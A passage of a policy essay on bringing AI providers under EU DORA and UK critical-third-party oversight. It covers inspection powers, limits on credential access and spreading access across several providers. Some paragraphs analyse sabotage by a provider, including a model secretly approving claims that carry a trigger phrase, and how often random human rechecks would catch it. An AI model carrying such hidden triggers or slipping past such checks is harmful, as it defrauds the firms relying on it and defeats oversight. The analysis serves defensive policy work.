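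OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. Google's cloud company is on both, but British supervision covers only the services the financial system depends on, so inspectors could examine Gemini only if it counted as one of them.

The other two providers come under the rules only indirectly. If a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, regulators can ask AWS how it manages that service, but their inspection powers cover AWS, not Anthropic. If the bank's programmers run Claude Code with a model that Anthropic hosts, the bank may not be using a supervised supplier.

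### What inspectors can demand

Under DORA, each critical supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect the supplier's premises. Morgan Lewis's *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) says the authorities assess how the supplier manages risk, reports incidents, uses subcontractors and secures its systems. The overseer then issues recommendations.

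A supplier that obstructs this work can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the penalty could reach $1 million a day and about $180 million in total. A supplier that cooperates but rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty, but the overseer can publish the refusal, and national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service.

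Under British rules, critical suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with severe disruption, take part in exercises with the firms they serve, and report major incidents. Claims Journal (2024) reports that regulators can require a "section 166" report, a review that collects information from inside the company. They can also order a supplier to do something or stop doing it. They cannot fine a supplier, but they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban its services to financial firms.

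| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU authorities | The Treasury |
| Companies on the list | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Financial penalty | Up to 1 percent of daily turnover per day, for obstruction | None |
| Last resort | Make financial firms stop using the service | Ban the supplier from serving financial firms |

In both systems, banks remain responsible for the suppliers they choose.

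### Pressure to add AI providers

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector could not do without. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first designations in July but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grew. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to join the list by the end of 2026, but the November round included none.

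European officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2 that AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria for critical suppliers in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable, but a supplier can volunteer for oversight. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says that about 30 supervisors were to start work in 2026, fewer than two for each designated company. The authorities would need more staff and different skills to examine OpenAI as well.

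### Two gaps in the rules

Shelby argues that regulators examine AI in two separate ways. Laws like the EU's AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a bank's services would survive losing it. A bank can comply with the AI laws and still have no way to operate without its model.

The resilience rules also measure failure mainly by how long a service is down. A model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed it. Shelby wants banks to limit errors as well as downtime, and to test whether employees can take over from the model. He acknowledges that monitoring errors is hard when the provider runs the model and can change it without notice.

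Shelby is concerned with accidents, but his proposal would also help against sabotage. Suppose the bank with 20,000 disputed card payments a day has employees recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions each day. If the model's error rate rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, they will find on average seven or eight mistakes instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 20 working days, they will find about 150 instead of 100. Chance usually shifts that total by only about 10, so the bank would have good reason to investigate, whether the cause was a bad update or deliberate interference.

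Selective sabotage would be much harder to catch. If the model wrongly approved ten claims a day because they contained a secret phrase, the daily sample would include at least one of them on fewer than a quarter of days.

Reed and colleagues point out that the bank is legally responsible for what its agent does, but much of the knowledge about the agent's risks is at the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it. Regulators mostly review what happened afterwards, using information from the firms they supervise. Reed and colleagues want regulators to supervise the whole supply chain, with access to logs and test results while agents are working and perhaps the power to suspend the agents. They also doubt that regulators have enough expertise to put this information together, and suggest that the major AI providers might have to do the analysis.

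That could work for accidental failures, which a provider usually wants to find. It would be a poor way to detect misuse by the provider, because the provider would be analyzing evidence against itself. Microsoft, a supplier on both lists, helped fund the research, but the shortage of experts is still real.

Reed and colleagues think supervisors would need to use AI themselves to watch agents continuously. A review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has recommended that the FCA develop such a system. If the FCA ran its supervising agents on a model from a company it was supervising, that company could influence its own inspection. The FCA would do better to use several companies' models, or an open-weight model on its own machines.

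### Do the rules reach deliberate misuse?

Regulators have good reason to focus on accidents. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside supplier, and that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major incidents. The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) reports that the CrowdStrike outage cost banks $1.15 billion.

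Still, several provisions are broad enough to cover a supplier that spies on its customers or tampers with their systems:

- DORA's overseers check whether a supplier protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, as well as whether its service stays up. They could ask Anthropic who can open its store of customers' tokens and whether one person can do it alone.
- DORA requires banks to limit access to their systems to what approved work needs. A regulator could object if a bank gave an AI provider a credential that opened every employee's files.
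- The British rules require a critical third party to act with integrity and to control changes to its services. Secretly altering one bank's model would break both rules.
- Both systems treat a serious loss of confidentiality as an incident, even if nothing stops working.

These provisions would help most against a dishonest employee or an intruder, because they would require an honest provider to tighten its controls in advance. They would help less against misuse by a provider's leaders, who control many of the records that inspectors would need. A provider that had misused its access would also be expected to report its own misuse.

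Inspections could still make misuse riskier for a provider's leaders, who would have to lie to inspectors or find employees willing to do so. An engineer who noticed something wrong would have an outside official to tell. The threat of losing every bank as a customer is also much more serious than DORA's fines, if the banks can manage without the provider.

### Ten firms and three providers

Financial authorities usually advise firms not to depend on one supplier. The European Central Bank recommends that firms prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Shelby wants firms to design their software so they can swap one company's model for another's. Forethought also favors buying from several AI companies, partly so that a secret loyalty in one company's models would not affect everything.

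This advice protects firms against losing service, but it can give each provider access to more firms. Suppose ten firms each use agents in their email, code and payment systems, and can buy from three AI providers, A, B and C.

| Arrangement | Firms each provider can enter | Systems each can enter, out of 30 | Effect if one provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses one provider | 3 or 4 | 9 or 12 | All agents stop at 3 or 4 firms |
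| Each firm gives all three providers access to everything | 10 | 30 | Work continues if the other two can take over |
| Each firm gives each provider one system | 10 | 10 | Agents stop in one system at every firm that assigned it to that provider |

If each provider is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, a firm with one provider has no agents 1 percent of the time, while a firm that can switch freely among three has none only one-millionth of the time. But if each provider also has a 1 percent chance per year of misusing its access or letting an intruder use it, having three providers instead of one raises the firm's yearly risk of such abuse from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

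Confining each provider to one system limits what it can do at any one firm, but the firms would also need to vary which provider they choose for each system. If all ten gave their email to provider A, it could read the whole group's mail, which could be very useful to someone who wanted to know what an entire industry was planning. Under the first arrangement, it could read the mail of at most four firms.

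The firms could recover most of the lost protection against outages by preparing a second provider for each system without giving it working credentials. If the first provider failed, a firm would issue new tokens to the second and cancel them later. An access broker could hold the unused credentials in the meantime. Switching would take longer than if the second provider already had access, and the firm would have to practice it, but an hour's delay seems acceptable for most office work. Agents that approve payments around the clock may need a second provider with permanent access.

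Regulators could improve their advice by asking about access as well as continuity. A bank that reports having three AI providers may survive an outage, but the regulator also needs to know which systems each provider can enter.

### Extending the rules beyond finance

No financial regulator will ask about the 1,501 credentials that the invented wholesaler has given its AI provider. Hospitals, law firms, newspapers and power companies use the same agents, and misuse there could do as much harm as at a bank. A regulator that sees only financial firms also cannot tell how far a provider's access extends across the economy. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers outside finance too, in services such as energy, transport and health.

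DORA's registers may be the most useful part to copy. They now list contracts and the work those contracts support. If large organizations also listed the systems that each provider's agents can reach, and whether the agents can change data there, officials could measure the access directly. The combined register would be a valuable target for spies, so organizations should never put credentials in it.

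Cost is a reasonable objection, since even some financial firms find DORA burdensome. The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports that stakeholders have asked for changes to make DORA more practical. Requiring every small business to keep a register would cost more than it was worth. Limiting registers to large organizations and inspections to a handful of AI providers would avoid most of that expense.

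Supervision could also entrench the largest suppliers. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes researchers' concern that EU regulators depend so much on big technology companies' expertise and infrastructure that the companies gain influence over the rules. Having AI providers analyze their own risks would make this worse. Cautious buyers might also treat designation as a seal of approval, which could be one reason AI companies are interested in joining. Britain forbids suppliers to imply that designation is an endorsement by regulators, but buyers may still assume it is.

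The most serious objection to supervision is that it gives governments more power over AI providers. A regulator that can ban a provider from serving banks, hospitals and power companies could use that threat to demand that the provider change its models or hand over information about its customers, much as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department put pressure on Anthropic in 2026. Financial regulators are usually more independent of ministers than those departments are, but a new regulator for the whole economy might not be.

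The leading AI providers are American, and Reed and colleagues expect that some governments will also object when other countries regulate their companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that European regulators already face doubts about how much control DORA gives them over American cloud companies, even with some of the companies' EU subsidiaries on the list.

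These objections are good reasons to limit the powers of any wider system. Inspectors could be allowed to check who can use customers' credentials, how a provider approves model changes and whether its records are complete, but not to read customers' data or dictate how a model answers. A provider should be able to challenge an order in court before it takes effect, except in a real emergency, and the regulator should have to publish its orders. Such a regulator would act more slowly than the Commerce Department did in June, but it would be much harder for a government to misuse.
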